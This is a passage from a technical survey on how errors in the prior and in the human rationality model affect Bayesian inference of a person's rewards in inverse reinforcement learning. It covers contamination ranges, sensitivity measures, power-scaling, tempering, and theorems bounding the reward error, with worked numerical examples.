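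| What may be contaminated | Range for "values A more" at ε = 0.1 | Smallest ε at which the range reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over the two rewards | 0.978–0.985 | 0.96 |
| Choice probabilities, same contamination at every choice | 0.929–0.991 | 0.32 |
| Choice probabilities, contamination free to change | 0.760–0.998 | 0.14 |
| Joint prior, planners with a fixed chance of taking A | 0.803–0.985 | 0.32 |
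| Joint prior, any planner | 0.01–0.9998 | 0.001 |

A machine that acts on the average of the two reward functions would take A whenever the probability of hypothesis A is above 0.5. At ε = 0.1, only the last row would leave the choice of A in doubt.

### Why errors in the likelihood add up

The prior matters much less here than the choice probabilities because it enters the log odds only once. At β = 1, each choice of A adds 1 to the log odds for hypothesis A and each choice of B subtracts 1, so seven choices of A and three of B give a total of 4. Contaminating the prior moves this total by at most ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, however many choices follow. If the choice probabilities are contaminated, every choice may add or subtract anything from 0.65 to 1.14 instead of 1, and the total after ten choices can lie anywhere between 1.15 and 6.03.

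Whether this threatens the conclusion depends on how lopsided the choices are. If the person takes A in 70 of a hundred rounds, the total lies between 11.5 and 60.3, and even the lower figure is overwhelming evidence for hypothesis A. With 60 of a hundred it is a different story:

| Choices of A | Probability of hypothesis A, no contamination | Range, contamination free to change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.88 | 0.35–0.99 |
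| 60 of 100 | above 0.99999999 | 0.002–1.00 |

As more choices are collected, the ordinary calculation becomes almost certain, while the range widens until it is uninformative. The range widens if the share of A stays between about 36% and 64%, and narrows otherwise.

The worst case requires the contamination to match the observed option every time. That would be a remarkable coincidence, though it is plausible if something the observer does not see, such as the person's mood, affected many of the choices. The worst case also requires slips that depend on the person's values. If the slips follow the same pattern whichever hypothesis is true, the range for seven choices out of ten is 0.929 to 0.990, even when the pattern changes from choice to choice. Ordinary carelessness and habits are therefore fairly harmless here, but impatience and loss aversion are more dangerous because their effect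 on a person's choices depends on the person's values.

Sprungk proved in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) that, for bounded likelihoods, a small enough change to the prior or the log-likelihood changes the posterior by at most a constant times the size of that change. The constant grows as the data become more informative and the posterior concentrates. But this is only an upper limit, and in the example of ten choices the change caused by a contaminated prior stays small. Some classes of likelihoods allow much larger changes, a phenomenon called Bayesian brittleness after *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013).

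Errors in the likelihood can also outweigh errors in the prior when there is only one observation. Ruggeri reports a comparison by Shyamalkumar in which a statistician estimates an unknown number from a single measurement of 4. The measurement errors are either normal or Cauchy, with the same median and quartiles. The prior is centred on 0, and any symmetric, single-peaked distribution around 0 may replace a tenth of it. The estimate ranges from 1.96 to 3.34 with normal errors and from 0.57 to 1.62 with Cauchy errors. These ranges do not overlap, so the choice of likelihood matters more than the allowed changes to the prior. For a measurement of 2, the ranges overlap and the choice of likelihood hardly matters.

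Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, agrees that imprecision in the likelihood typically matters more than imprecision in the prior. But he considers only priors, because statisticians can usually deal with a doubtful likelihood by testing it against rival models. That approach is sensible in most of statistics, but it fails for inferred values because rival models of rationality can predict the same behaviour while implying opposite preferences.

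Other work treats contamination as a fault in the data. *Bayesian Robustness* (2019) assumes that each observation is corrupt with probability ε and tries to recover the posterior that the clean observations alone would give. This suits a faulty sensor that occasionally reports absurd values, but when a person chooses between two options, neither choice looks absurd, so an observer cannot tell which three or four of ten choices were slips. *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent* (2026) contaminates the prior and the likelihood of a regression model by separate amounts and derives bounds on its predictions. Separate amounts would also make sense when inferring rewards, since an observer may trust the prior and the rationality model to very different degrees.

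### How large should ε be?

For choice probabilities, an observer can compare ε with measured choice rates. With two options, the contaminated probability can lie anywhere in an interval of width ε. The observer could give people several tasks in which one option is known to be worth one unit more, and record how often they take it. With β = 1, an ε of 0.1 is large enough if the rate stays between 66% and 76% across tasks. For a one-unit difference, this interval also corresponds to values of β from 0.65 to 1.14, so it covers moderate errors in the rationality parameter. Again, the tasks with known rewards may not resemble the others.

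An ε of 0.1 is much too small to cover the impatient person. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, someone who values B one unit more than A chooses A 27% of the time. Raising that to 70% requires an ε of 0.59. With an ε that large, the probability of hypothesis A can fall to 0.03 even if the contamination is the same at every choice. Choosing a small ε therefore means assuming that people mostly follow the Boltzmann-rational model and sometimes depart from it. Anyone who believes people have a strong, persistent bias needs a different base model.

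An observer who has no good way of choosing ε can instead ask how much contamination it would take to undo the conclusion. The last column of the table gives the answer for ten choices. Making a preference for B as probable as a preference for A would require replacing 96% of the prior over the two rewards, but only 14% of the choice probabilities if the contamination can differ from one choice to the next. The observer still has to judge whether 14% is a lot, but can do so knowing that this much could undo the conclusion.

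The effect of a fixed ε can also vary greatly with the data. Sivaganesan studied a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2, and allowed a tenth of it to be replaced as long as the result kept a single peak at 0. After a measurement of 1, the interval that has 95% probability under the base prior has between 94.5% and 95.1% under the others. After a measurement of 3, which is less likely under the base prior, the corresponding interval has between 86.1% and 96.3%. Pericchi explains that classes built around a base prior become less precise when the data conflict with it.

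### Restricted classes

Allowing every possible contamination simplifies the mathematics but gives poor answers. Ruggeri lists this class among the "useless" ones for which the range is easy to compute. Bonhomme (2019), in *Discussion of "Estimation under Ambiguity"*, warns that the worst case over a large class may be uninformative. Pericchi notes that if the class contains all distributions, the posterior probabilities usually range from 0 to 1.

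Statisticians respond by excluding priors that nobody believes in, such as one that puts a tenth of its probability on a single point. Few people who doubt a prior would regard one exact value as the alternative. Berger and Berliner therefore also considered contaminations that are symmetric with one peak, and contaminations that leave the whole prior with one peak. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) works out the ranges for single-peaked contaminations, with and without symmetry.

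Such restrictions can narrow the range of conclusions a good deal. In an example by Berger and O'Hagan that Ruggeri reproduces, the statistician fixes only the prior probabilities of six intervals. The posterior probability that an unknown number lies between 1 and 2 then ranges from 0.265 to 0.625. Requiring the prior to have a single peak narrows this to 0.353 to 0.473. Giacomini and colleagues describe another kind of class, which contains every prior within a chosen distance of the base prior. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite for a prior that puts weight where the base prior has none. This excludes priors that give positive probability to a single value of a continuous reward.

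Another approach is to report conclusions that depend less on the prior. Wasserman (1989) showed that the posterior probability of sets consisting of the parameter values with the highest likelihood changes little when the prior is contaminated. This does not help if the likelihood itself is in doubt.

A reasonable restriction on the choice probabilities is harder to specify. Requiring slips to be unrelated to the person's values gives a fairly narrow range, 0.929 to 0.990, but it does so by excluding the biases that cause most concern. Ruggeri also lists the interpretation of the parameter as a problem for contaminated likelihoods. Once β is fixed, "values A one unit more" means that the person has specific odds of choosing A. If a tenth of the choices can follow any other rule, the phrase no longer determines those odds, and the observer needs another definition of a unit of value.

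Restrictions on the rewards are easier to defend. Skalse and Abate, whose work on misspecified behavioural models comes closest to such an analysis, state their theorems for any chosen set of reward functions. A method that fails for some conceivable reward may still work for most plausible ones. For example, if the observer knows that the person is not indifferent between A and B, the lower probability under a contaminated prior rises from 0.894 back to 0.978. However, restricting the rewards does not rule out the impatient person, because hypothesis B was plausible from the start.

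### Computing the range for realistic models

A pocket calculator is enough to find the range for two rewards and ten choices. But realistic models may have hundreds of reward parameters, and researchers represent the posterior by thousands of samples, which can be slow to draw. A conventional global analysis has to draw new samples for many alternative assumptions or reweight the old ones, and reweighting can be unreliable. According to Odnoblyudova and colleagues, this computational burden is the main reason practitioners rarely perform global analyses.

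Their method needs samples from only one posterior, the reference posterior that the researcher would have computed anyway. For each alternative, it calculates the Fisher divergence:

average over the samples θ of ‖∇ log p_ref(θ) − ∇ log p_alt(θ)‖²

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which measures how steeply the log posterior rises or falls as each parameter changes. Bayes' rule contains a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This constant is usually the hard part to compute, but it disappears in the gradient of the logarithm.

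The ten choices illustrate this if the difference in value, d, can be any size. At β = 1, the likelihood peaks at d = 0.85, so its slope there is zero. At β = 2, the slope of the log-likelihood at the same point is −2.9, because a smaller difference would fit better. An algorithm can therefore use a sample at d = 0.85 to detect that a higher β would shift the posterior towards smaller differences, without drawing any samples for β = 2. It squares the difference between the slopes, averages this over all the samples, and searches a chosen interval for the β that makes the average largest.

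Odnoblyudova and colleagues prove that, for any one alternative, the error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, whatever the number of parameters. For many common priors, and for a weight that multiplies the whole log-likelihood, the divergence is a convex quadratic function of the assumptions. If each assumption can vary only within fixed limits, the largest divergence is at a corner of the permitted region, so it is enough to check the corners. This shortcut does not work for the rationality parameter β, because β also appears inside the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Finding the maximum over β would need a general-purpose optimiser, which is practical when only a few assumptions vary.

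One of their tests used 62 June temperatures from Kilpisjärvi in Finland, a model with seven parameters, and a prior with 14 adjustable numbers. Drawing the samples took about 15 seconds, and a general-purpose search for the worst prior took about another 15. Checking all 16,384 corners took around 500 times less computation than that search. Because the prior treated the parameters as independent, the researchers could also check just 28 corners, which took around 1,000 times less.

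The worst prior they found had almost no visible effect on the model's temperature predictions. Stable predictions are useful to a forecaster, but they would do little to reassure someone inferring values, who needs to know the parameters. The divergence measures changes in the inferred parameters and, when the posteriors have suitably thin tails, also limits how far the posterior averages can move.

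Applying the method to rewards would require them to be continuous, since a choice between two fixed hypotheses has no gradient. The divergence also depends on the units of reward. Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged but divides the divergence by four. Odnoblyudova and colleagues advise against reading much into its raw value in any case, and recommend using it for comparisons, such as which of two assumptions the posterior is more sensitive to. More importantly, the search can vary only the numbers that the researcher has made adjustable, such as β or a discount factor, and only between set limits, so it will not find a bias that nobody has put into the model.

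## Which assumption does the conclusion depend on most?

A realistic model of a person contains many numbers that could be wrong: the rationality parameter β, the discount factor, and a probability for each of the person's beliefs about the world. Searching a whole interval for the worst case takes effort, so to decide which numbers to search, an observer can first measure how fast the inferred reward changes when one assumption moves slightly from its chosen value. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, call this rate the local sensitivity and define it as the derivative of a posterior average with respect to the assumption. They distinguish it from robustness because assessing robustness also requires judging how much change is too much.

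### From a derivative to a covariance

Let t stand for the assumption and g(R) for whatever the observer wants to know about the reward function R, such as the reward of one option. Bayes' rule gives each R a weight w(R), its prior probability times the likelihood L(R), and the posterior average of g is

E[g] = Σ g(R) w(R) / Σ w(R)

If t appears only in the likelihood, then w(R) changes with t at the rate w(R)D(R), where D(R) is the derivative of log L(R) with respect to t. The quotient rule gives

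dE[g]/dt = Σ g(R) w(R) D(R) / Σ w(R) − E[g] × Σ w(R) D(R) / Σ w(R)

= E[gD] − E[g] E[D] = Cov(g, D)

The posterior average therefore rises if the change in t favours the reward functions for which g is large. Giordano and colleagues note that statisticians have published versions of this identity many times since at least 1986. It is useful because a researcher who already has samples from the reward posterior can compute g and D for each sample and take their covariance, without drawing new samples.

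For the person who took A seven times out of ten, g is 1 under hypothesis A and 0 under hypothesis B, so its average is the probability that the person values A more. At β = 1, D is 7 − 7.31 = −0.31 under hypothesis A and 3 − 7.31 = −4.31 under hypothesis B. Raising β makes this mixed record less probable under both hypotheses, but much more steeply under hypothesis B, where seven choices were slips instead of three. The covariance is 0.982 × 0.018 × 4, so the probability of hypothesis A rises by about 0.07 per unit of β.

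A straight line with this slope predicts a probability of 0.95 at β = 0.5, where the true value is 0.88, and an impossible 1.05 at β = 2. The slope is small at β = 1 because the probability is already close to one and cannot rise much further. At β = 0.5 the slope is 0.42, six times as steep. Working in log odds would remove this error here, since the log odds are exactly 4β, but few models have a scale on which the output is linear in the parameter. Odnoblyudova and colleagues regard local measures as relevant only to small changes.

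A small slope also doesn't protect against other kinds of error. If a person chooses A 700 times in a thousand, the slope with respect to β is practically zero, because no plausible β would overturn the preference for A. But an impatient person who values B more could have made the same choices.

The identity can rank observations as well as assumptions. *PosCoSeA* (Ohkubo and Iba, 2026) multiplies each observation's log-likelihood by a weight that is normally 1. Setting the weight to 0 deletes the observation. The derivative with respect to that weight is the covariance between g and the observation's log-likelihood. In the running example it is 0.018 for each choice of A, so deleting one such choice should lower the probability from 0.982 to 0.964, although the exact figure is 0.953.

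Ohkubo and Iba tested the approximation on simulated data sets of 50, 100 and 200 observations, deliberately using a regression model that left out some of the variation in the data. The predicted effects of deleting each observation correlated strongly with the effects they found by refitting the model. The same check could show whether an inferred preference depends on a few unusual decisions.

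### Ranking β, impatience and false beliefs

In the Boltzmann-rational model, D is a sum over the observed actions. For β, each action a in state s contributes

Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, b) over all actions b

and for any other assumption t it contributes

β × [∂Q(s, a)/∂t − average of ∂Q(s, b)/∂t over all actions b]

Both averages weight the actions by their probabilities under the model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) derives the second expression for a model with β = 1, where t can be a reward weight or a parameter of the person's beliefs about what follows an action. The paper uses the expression to estimate rewards and beliefs together, but the same derivatives can go into the covariance.

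Here is a made-up example of the ranking. Option A gives one unit of reward at once. Option B pays off two steps later, and only if a chance event goes well. The observer wants to infer how much B is worth to the person when it pays off, and starts by treating 0, 1, 2 and 3 units as equally likely. The base model has β = 1, a discount factor of 0.9, and a belief that B pays off with probability 0.8. The person again takes A seven times and B three times. The average inferred reward of B is 0.64.

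| Assumption | Slope of B's inferred reward | Change considered | Predicted effect | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | −1.90 | 0.9 to 0.8 | +0.19 | +0.21 |
| Believed chance that B pays off | −1.07 | 0.8 to 0.7 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| β | −0.08 | 1 to 0.5 | +0.04 | +0.21 |
| β | −0.08 | 1 to 2 | −0.08 | +0.20 |

The slopes alone do not give a fair ranking, because a change of one unit is moderate for β but covers the whole possible range of a discount factor. The observer has to multiply each slope by a plausible error in that parameter. *Sensitivity Analysis for Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Roos, Martins and colleagues, 2015) deals with the same problem for priors by moving every prior the same small distance and dividing the resulting change in the posterior by that distance. A ratio above one means the posterior moved more than the prior.

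By the predicted effects, the discount factor matters most and β hardly matters, but by the exact effects, β matters as much as the discount factor. The slope for β is small only because the inferred reward is near its lowest point at β = 1. With a lower β, the choices are weaker evidence, so the estimate stays closer to the prior average of 1.5. With a higher β, a seven-to-three split suggests that the person is nearly indifferent, so B must be worth more than it seemed. These two effects almost cancel at β = 1, so the slope alone can't show whether β matters. Recalculating the posterior at two or three other values of β would reveal its influence.

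The slopes for the discount factor give more accurate estimates. At a discount factor of 0.5, the line predicts an inferred reward of 1.40 for B, and the exact figure is 1.42. Both exceed A's reward of one unit, so this error reverses the inferred preference, while halving or doubling β does not. This fits the theoretical results in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which show that many behavioural models can be highly sensitive to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, while an error in β alone preserves the ordering of policies. The paper calls the discount factor result surprising, since researchers often choose that number rather arbitrarily.

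A ranking does not show which assumption is wrong. In this example, the discount factor and the belief affect behaviour only through their product, 0.9² × 0.8, so we cannot tell impatience from pessimism using the ten choices. Wei and colleagues had to constrain the estimated beliefs for much the same reason.

Larger decision problems need more computation because changing one belief alters the value of every later state. Herman and colleagues split the derivative of a Q-value into the direct effect on the reward, the effect of changed beliefs about the next state, and the effects passed back from later decisions. These form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve directly or by repeated updating.

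They rely on "soft" Q-values. Ordinary Q-values use the maximum over later actions, which makes them non-differentiable, as *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out. Where two later actions are equally good, the Q-value's slope can depend on which way the assumption moves.

### Why some measures grow with the data

The examples so far vary one number at a time. Statisticians have also measured how fast the posterior can change under any small alteration of the prior. They mix a little of another prior into the base prior, divide the change in the posterior by the change in the prior, and take the largest ratio over all priors that could be mixed in. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, showed that this ratio grows in proportion to n^(k/2) for n observations and k parameters, even though more data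 normally bring people with different priors closer together. A hundred times as much data makes the ratio ten times as large with one parameter and a million times as large with six.

The ratio equals the highest likelihood divided by the average likelihood under the base prior because, as with the ε-contamination ranges, the worst contamination puts all its weight on the parameter values that fit best. As data accumulate, the values that still fit well shrink to a region whose width is proportional to 1/√n in each of the k directions. The base prior gives this region a share of its probability proportional to n^(−k/2), so the ratio grows in proportion to n^(k/2). This growth occurs when rewards can take any value. With only two equally probable reward functions, as in the running example, the ratio can never exceed two.

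Excluding single-point priors does not solve the problem. Gustafson and Wasserman proved that the ratio grows just as fast for some classes of smooth priors that closely resemble the base prior. It also grows as fast when the contamination can be any normal distribution, because a very narrow one is concentrated almost at a single point.

Under tighter restrictions, sensitivity to the prior does shrink as data increase. In a model with normal data and a normal prior, the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the only contaminations allowed are normal distributions with the same variance as the base prior. Another approach allows any normal distribution, but it multiplies powers of that distribution's density and the base prior's instead of averaging the two, and it measures the changes with a different distance. For a sample mean of 1, the resulting measure falls from 0.314 with five observations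 to 0.023 with a hundred.

Gustafson (1996), in *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*, studied posterior averages instead of the whole posterior. He used a family of classes indexed by a number p. The case p = 1 is the ε-contamination class, and larger values of p exclude priors that pile probability onto small regions. The worst-case sensitivity is proportional to

n^(−(1 − k/p)/2)

so it vanishes with more data only if p is larger than k. For one parameter and p = 1 it stays constant, although the full range over an ε-contamination class does shrink, which makes the local measure a poor guide to the global one. With p = 2 it falls slowly and still registers a conflict between the prior and the data. As p goes to infinity it falls faster, but in large samples it no longer depends on the prior at all.

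The more parameters a model has, the milder the alterations must be for the measure to give sensible results, which is awkward for reward functions because they may have hundreds. Gustafson and Wasserman also warn that a class that is too small may understate the sensitivity. Both sets of results hold only if enough data would determine the parameters, and this condition fails for rewards when the planner is also unknown.

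### Power-scaling

Power-scaling, a practical tool described in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021), also multiplies powers of densities. It raises either the prior or the likelihood to a power α close to 1 and tracks how the posterior changes. An α above 1 gives that component more weight than in the original model, and for the likelihood this resembles having more observations. Values below 1 have the opposite effect. To scale the likelihood, the method reweights the existing posterior samples by L(R)^(α − 1). At α = 1, the slope of a quantity's posterior average with respect to α is the posterior covariance between that quantity and the log-likelihood.

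In the running example, power-scaling the likelihood and changing β are the same operation. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is exp(4β), and raising it to the power α gives exp(4αβ), which is what a rationality parameter of αβ would give. In general the two differ. Raising the Boltzmann probability of an action to the power α gives a log-probability of

αβQ(s, a) − α log Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

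whereas replacing β by αβ gives

αβQ(s, a) − log Σ exp(αβQ(s, b))

The first terms agree, but the normalising terms differ by an amount that usually depends on the reward function. This difference cancels in the running example only because the two hypotheses assign the same two rewards to opposite options.

Adding the hypothesis that the person is indifferent breaks the symmetry. At β = 1, the likelihood ratio of hypothesis A to indifference is 2.2 for the ten choices. Squaring the likelihood raises this ratio to 4.9, while doubling β lowers it to 0.7. Someone with β = 2 who valued A one unit more would take B only 12% of the time, so three choices of B in ten count heavily against that hypothesis. If the difference in value can be any size, squaring the likelihood narrows the peak at 0.85 units, while doubling β moves it to 0.42.

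Bajgar and colleagues gave their algorithm wrong values of β in small grid worlds. With few demonstrations, it did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one, and slight underestimates of β seemed safer overall than overestimates. This may be because a low β weakens the evidence, much as a power below 1 does, which guards against reading too much into a few actions.

Kallioinen and colleagues compare the effects of scaling the prior and the likelihood to diagnose problems. If the posterior changes when either is scaled, this suggests that the prior and the data conflict. If it changes with the prior but hardly with the likelihood, the data contain little information about the question. They treat a value of 0.05 on their distance-based scale as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal distribution, this corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations when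 α changes by a factor of two.

One test predicted body fat from 13 simpler measurements. Using the same prior for every coefficient looked harmless, but the coefficient for wrist size had sensitivity scores of 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood. Wrist sizes vary much less than waist sizes, so the prior was unintentionally strict for that coefficient. After the researchers adjusted the priors to the spread of each measurement, the wrist estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and its sensitivity to the prior disappeared.

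The second pattern would appear when the observer compares a patient person who values A more with an impatient one who values B more. Suppose the observer's prior favours the patient person by 9 to 1. The ten choices leave the odds at 8.8 to 1, because both explanations fit almost equally well. Squaring the likelihood lowers the odds only to 8.6 to 1, but squaring the prior raises them to 79 to 1. The test would correctly show that the observer favours the patient person because of the prior, provided the observer had included the impatient person in the model.

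Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *priorsense*, provide the method as a free R package. They caution that a reassuring result rules out only sensitivity to power-scaling, which cannot, for instance, shift a distribution sideways without changing anything else. They also advise against adjusting priors repeatedly until the warnings stop. Sugasawa (2024), in *Prior Sensitivity Analysis without Model Re-fit*, criticises the method's narrow range of alternative priors and warns that the reweighting may become impractical with many parameters. His method compares the posteriors under two chosen priors using samples from only one posterior, but it does not yet cover changes to the likelihood.

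### Tempered posteriors

Some statisticians use a power below 1 as a remedy instead of a test. If the likelihood is probably wrong, they raise it to a power such as 0.5 and report the resulting "tempered" posterior. For the ten choices, a power of 0.5 lowers the probability of hypothesis A from 0.982 to 0.88. The drawback is that the observer then needs twice as many choices to reach the same confidence, even if the original model was right.

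Tempering widens the posterior but, for a fixed power and a large sample, leaves its mean unchanged, according to a proof cited in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026). An observer who wrongly assumes patience will therefore still infer the wrong preference. If 700 of 1,000 choices are A, a power of 0.5 reduces the log odds for hypothesis A from 400 to 200, which is still near-certainty.

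Choosing the power is also difficult. Ray and colleagues ran simulations with a regression model that omitted an important variable. Bayesian cross-validation, a common method, gave powers that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of observations n grew, so the total weight of the data barely increased. Methods of this kind can also give an infinite power, which puts all the probability on the single best-fitting value.

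Comparing predictions gives little help in choosing the power. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that in moderate to large samples, all powers within a fixed range give practically the same predictions, whether or not the model is right. Tempering can improve predictions in small samples, but it does not restore accurate probabilities when the model is wrong. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines a recent proposal to choose the power by testing whether the fitted model could have produced the observed data. In the standard Gaussian linear model, that test cannot distinguish between powers at any sample size.

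## Can a small error in the rationality model cause a large error in the inferred reward?

Sensitivity checks apply to one set of data at a time. Two groups have proved theorems that help an observer judge in advance how much a nearly correct rationality model can distort the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an enormous error in the reward. They also proved that this cannot happen under certain conditions. Skalse and Abate proved that a tiny mistake about a person's discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong, while any mistake about β is harmless. These results are compatible because they use different definitions of small and large errors.

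### A demonstrator almost identical to the model

The observer in Hong and colleagues' theorems does not compute a reward posterior. The observer simply picks the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions most probable. Error in the rationality model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real action probabilities and the assumed ones:

KL = Σ P_true(a) log(P_true(a) / P_model(a))

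The divergence is zero when the model's predicted probabilities match how often the person takes each action. If a person takes action A 70% of the time and the model predicts 73%, the divergence is 0.002. If the model predicts 27%, the divergence is 0.40.

The pessimistic theorem concerns actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any recorded actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a demonstrator who stays within that limit in every state and for every reward function, but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of parameters. Hong and colleagues also require each recorded action to be the one this demonstrator was most likely to take, so that the result does not depend on an unlikely sample.

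Their example has a single action, a number a between 0 and 1, with the reward

r(a) = a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ)

Suppose a demonstrator chooses a number a. Someone with θ close to 1 likes large numbers, and someone with θ close to 0 likes small ones. The observer assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. This is correct unless θ is below 0.001, in which case the demonstrator greatly overvalues a tiny window of numbers around a = 1, and their probability density there is a billion times what the model predicts. If a demonstrator with θ below 0.001 chooses a = 1, the observer wrongly infers that θ is close to 1.

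The two policies are close only if the window is extremely narrow. At a width of 10⁻¹², the divergence is about 0.006, and the demonstrator lands in the window roughly three times in ten thousand. So a = 1 is the most likely action only in the sense that the density peaks there. Nearly all of the demonstrator's other choices would follow the assumed model, and an observer with a long record of them would infer the right θ. Hong and colleagues call their construction adversarial and consider it unlikely in practice, because it places the bias at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

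A choice between two options has no such window. At β = 1, the model predicts that someone who values B one unit more than A will take A 27% of the time. If they take A at least as often as B, the divergence from the model is at least 0.12. An observer who assumes the divergence is at most 0.1 can therefore rule out that this person values B one unit more than A.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan found the same contrast for Bayesian inference in general in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. Inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, but with continuous data, two statisticians whose models are arbitrarily close can draw opposite conclusions from the same observations. Sprungk's stability theorem does not contradict this, because it compares the log-likelihoods of the data actually observed. In the one-action example, those log-likelihoods differ by ln(10⁹), or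 about 21, when θ is close to 0, so this demonstrator is far from the assumed model by Sprungk's measure.

Ordinary human biases look different from the billionfold spike. Impatience, for example, shifts many choices by a moderate amount, so this kind of brittleness is probably not the main danger when inferring people's values.

### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues' optimistic theorem needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the log-probability of an action against the reward parameters. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature c. Both the assumed model and the real demonstrator have to satisfy this. Then

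average of ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL

The left side averages over possible data sets, and the right side averages over the states the demonstrator visits. The right side uses only the true reward parameters, so it doesn't measure the model's errors about people with other values, which may be large.

With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood under the assumed model peaks at the inferred parameters. Because of the curvature, moving from the peak to the true parameters lowers it by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. That drop equals the divergence at the true parameters minus the divergence at the peak. A divergence is never negative, so the drop is at most the divergence at the true parameters.

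Suppose the difference in value between A and B can be anything from −2 to 2 units, and the observer assumes β = 1. Then c is 0.105. For a person who values A one unit more but takes it 70% of the time instead of 73%, the theorem limits the error to 0.21 units, and the actual error is 0.15. For the impatient person who values B one unit more and still takes A 70% of the time, the limit is 2.8 units, and the actual error is 1.8. The theorem still holds for this person, but it doesn't rule out a large error because the model was far off to begin with. The theorem guarantees that the observer gets the direction of a one-unit preference right only if the divergence is below about 0.05, which means that someone who values A one unit more would have to take it at least 58% of the time.

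The constant c can easily be very small. If the difference in value has no upper limit, c is zero for the Boltzmann-rational model, because the curve flattens out once a choice is practically certain. c is also small when demonstrators are reliable. At β = 4, it falls to 0.005 in the example, which makes the bound about twenty times looser. The theorem also doesn't account for sampling error, because Hong and colleagues assume that the true parameters are the ones that best fit the recorded data under the correct model. The bound is therefore zero when the model is correct, even though ten choices could never determine a difference in value exactly.

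For two biases, they also bound the divergence itself. With |A| actions, rewards of at most R_max and "soft" Q-values, a person who plans with discount factor g when the observer assumes γ has

KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ − g| / ((1 − γ)(1 − g))

and a person with false beliefs about what follows an action has

KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

where Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities for any action. Halving the observer's mistake about beliefs therefore halves the limit on the divergence. As numbers, these limits are very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is 3.6, nine times the divergence of the impatient person above.

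*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) has a bound with a similar structure, but for errors in the estimated choice probabilities instead of errors in the model. The error in the reward splits into one part from the estimated Q-values and another from the logarithm of the estimated policy. The policy part grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The logarithm also makes the inferred reward very sensitive to small errors in the probabilities of rare actions. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, mistaking a choice probability of 0.1% for 0.2% changes the inferred value by 0.69 units, as much as mistaking 50% for 67%.

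It is hard to tell whether log-concavity is a reasonable assumption about people. Roughly, it requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it doesn't become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues point out that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But they found an exception in a grid of nine squares. Going up from the centre is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, and a worse move in between. A recorded step upwards then fits two separate ranges of rewards, and a slight error in the model could shift the inferred reward from one range to the other. Their experiments fit the optimistic theorem, but they warn that anyone who relies on it when log-concavity fails may make a catastrophically bad inference without noticing.

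### Comparing rewards by the choices they recommend

Skalse and Abate object to measuring errors by the distance between reward parameters. Doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way but changes no preferences. Conversely, a person who values A at 0.01 and B at 0 has almost the same parameters as one who values A at 0 and B at 0.01, though they want opposite things. Hong and colleagues used this distance because they saw no way to bound the loss in performance. A machine may later use the inferred reward in an environment nobody has specified yet, and some environments would amplify even a small error in that reward.

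Skalse and Abate wanted a distance that is small only when it would be safe to pursue the inferred reward in place of the true one. They use the STARC distance, which takes three steps to compute:

1. Remove everything that has no effect on how policies rank. This includes bonuses for entering a state that an equal charge for leaving it cancels. It also includes shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of one action that leave its average unchanged. Among all the reward functions that differ only in these ways, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
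2. Rescale the result so that its squares add up to one.
3. Take half the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

For a single choice, the first step only subtracts the average. A person might value options A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0, but take A nine times in ten and otherwise pick B or C at random. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that A is much better than B and C, and that B and C are equally good. After subtracting the average and rescaling, the true rewards are (0.62, 0.15, −0.77) and the inferred rewards are (0.82, −0.41, −0.41). Half the distance between them is 0.35.

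A distance of 0.5 is already a poor result, because it is the distance between any set of preferences and complete indifference. Skalse and Abate describe it as the distance between nearly orthogonal reward functions, but by the formula 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle gives 0.71.

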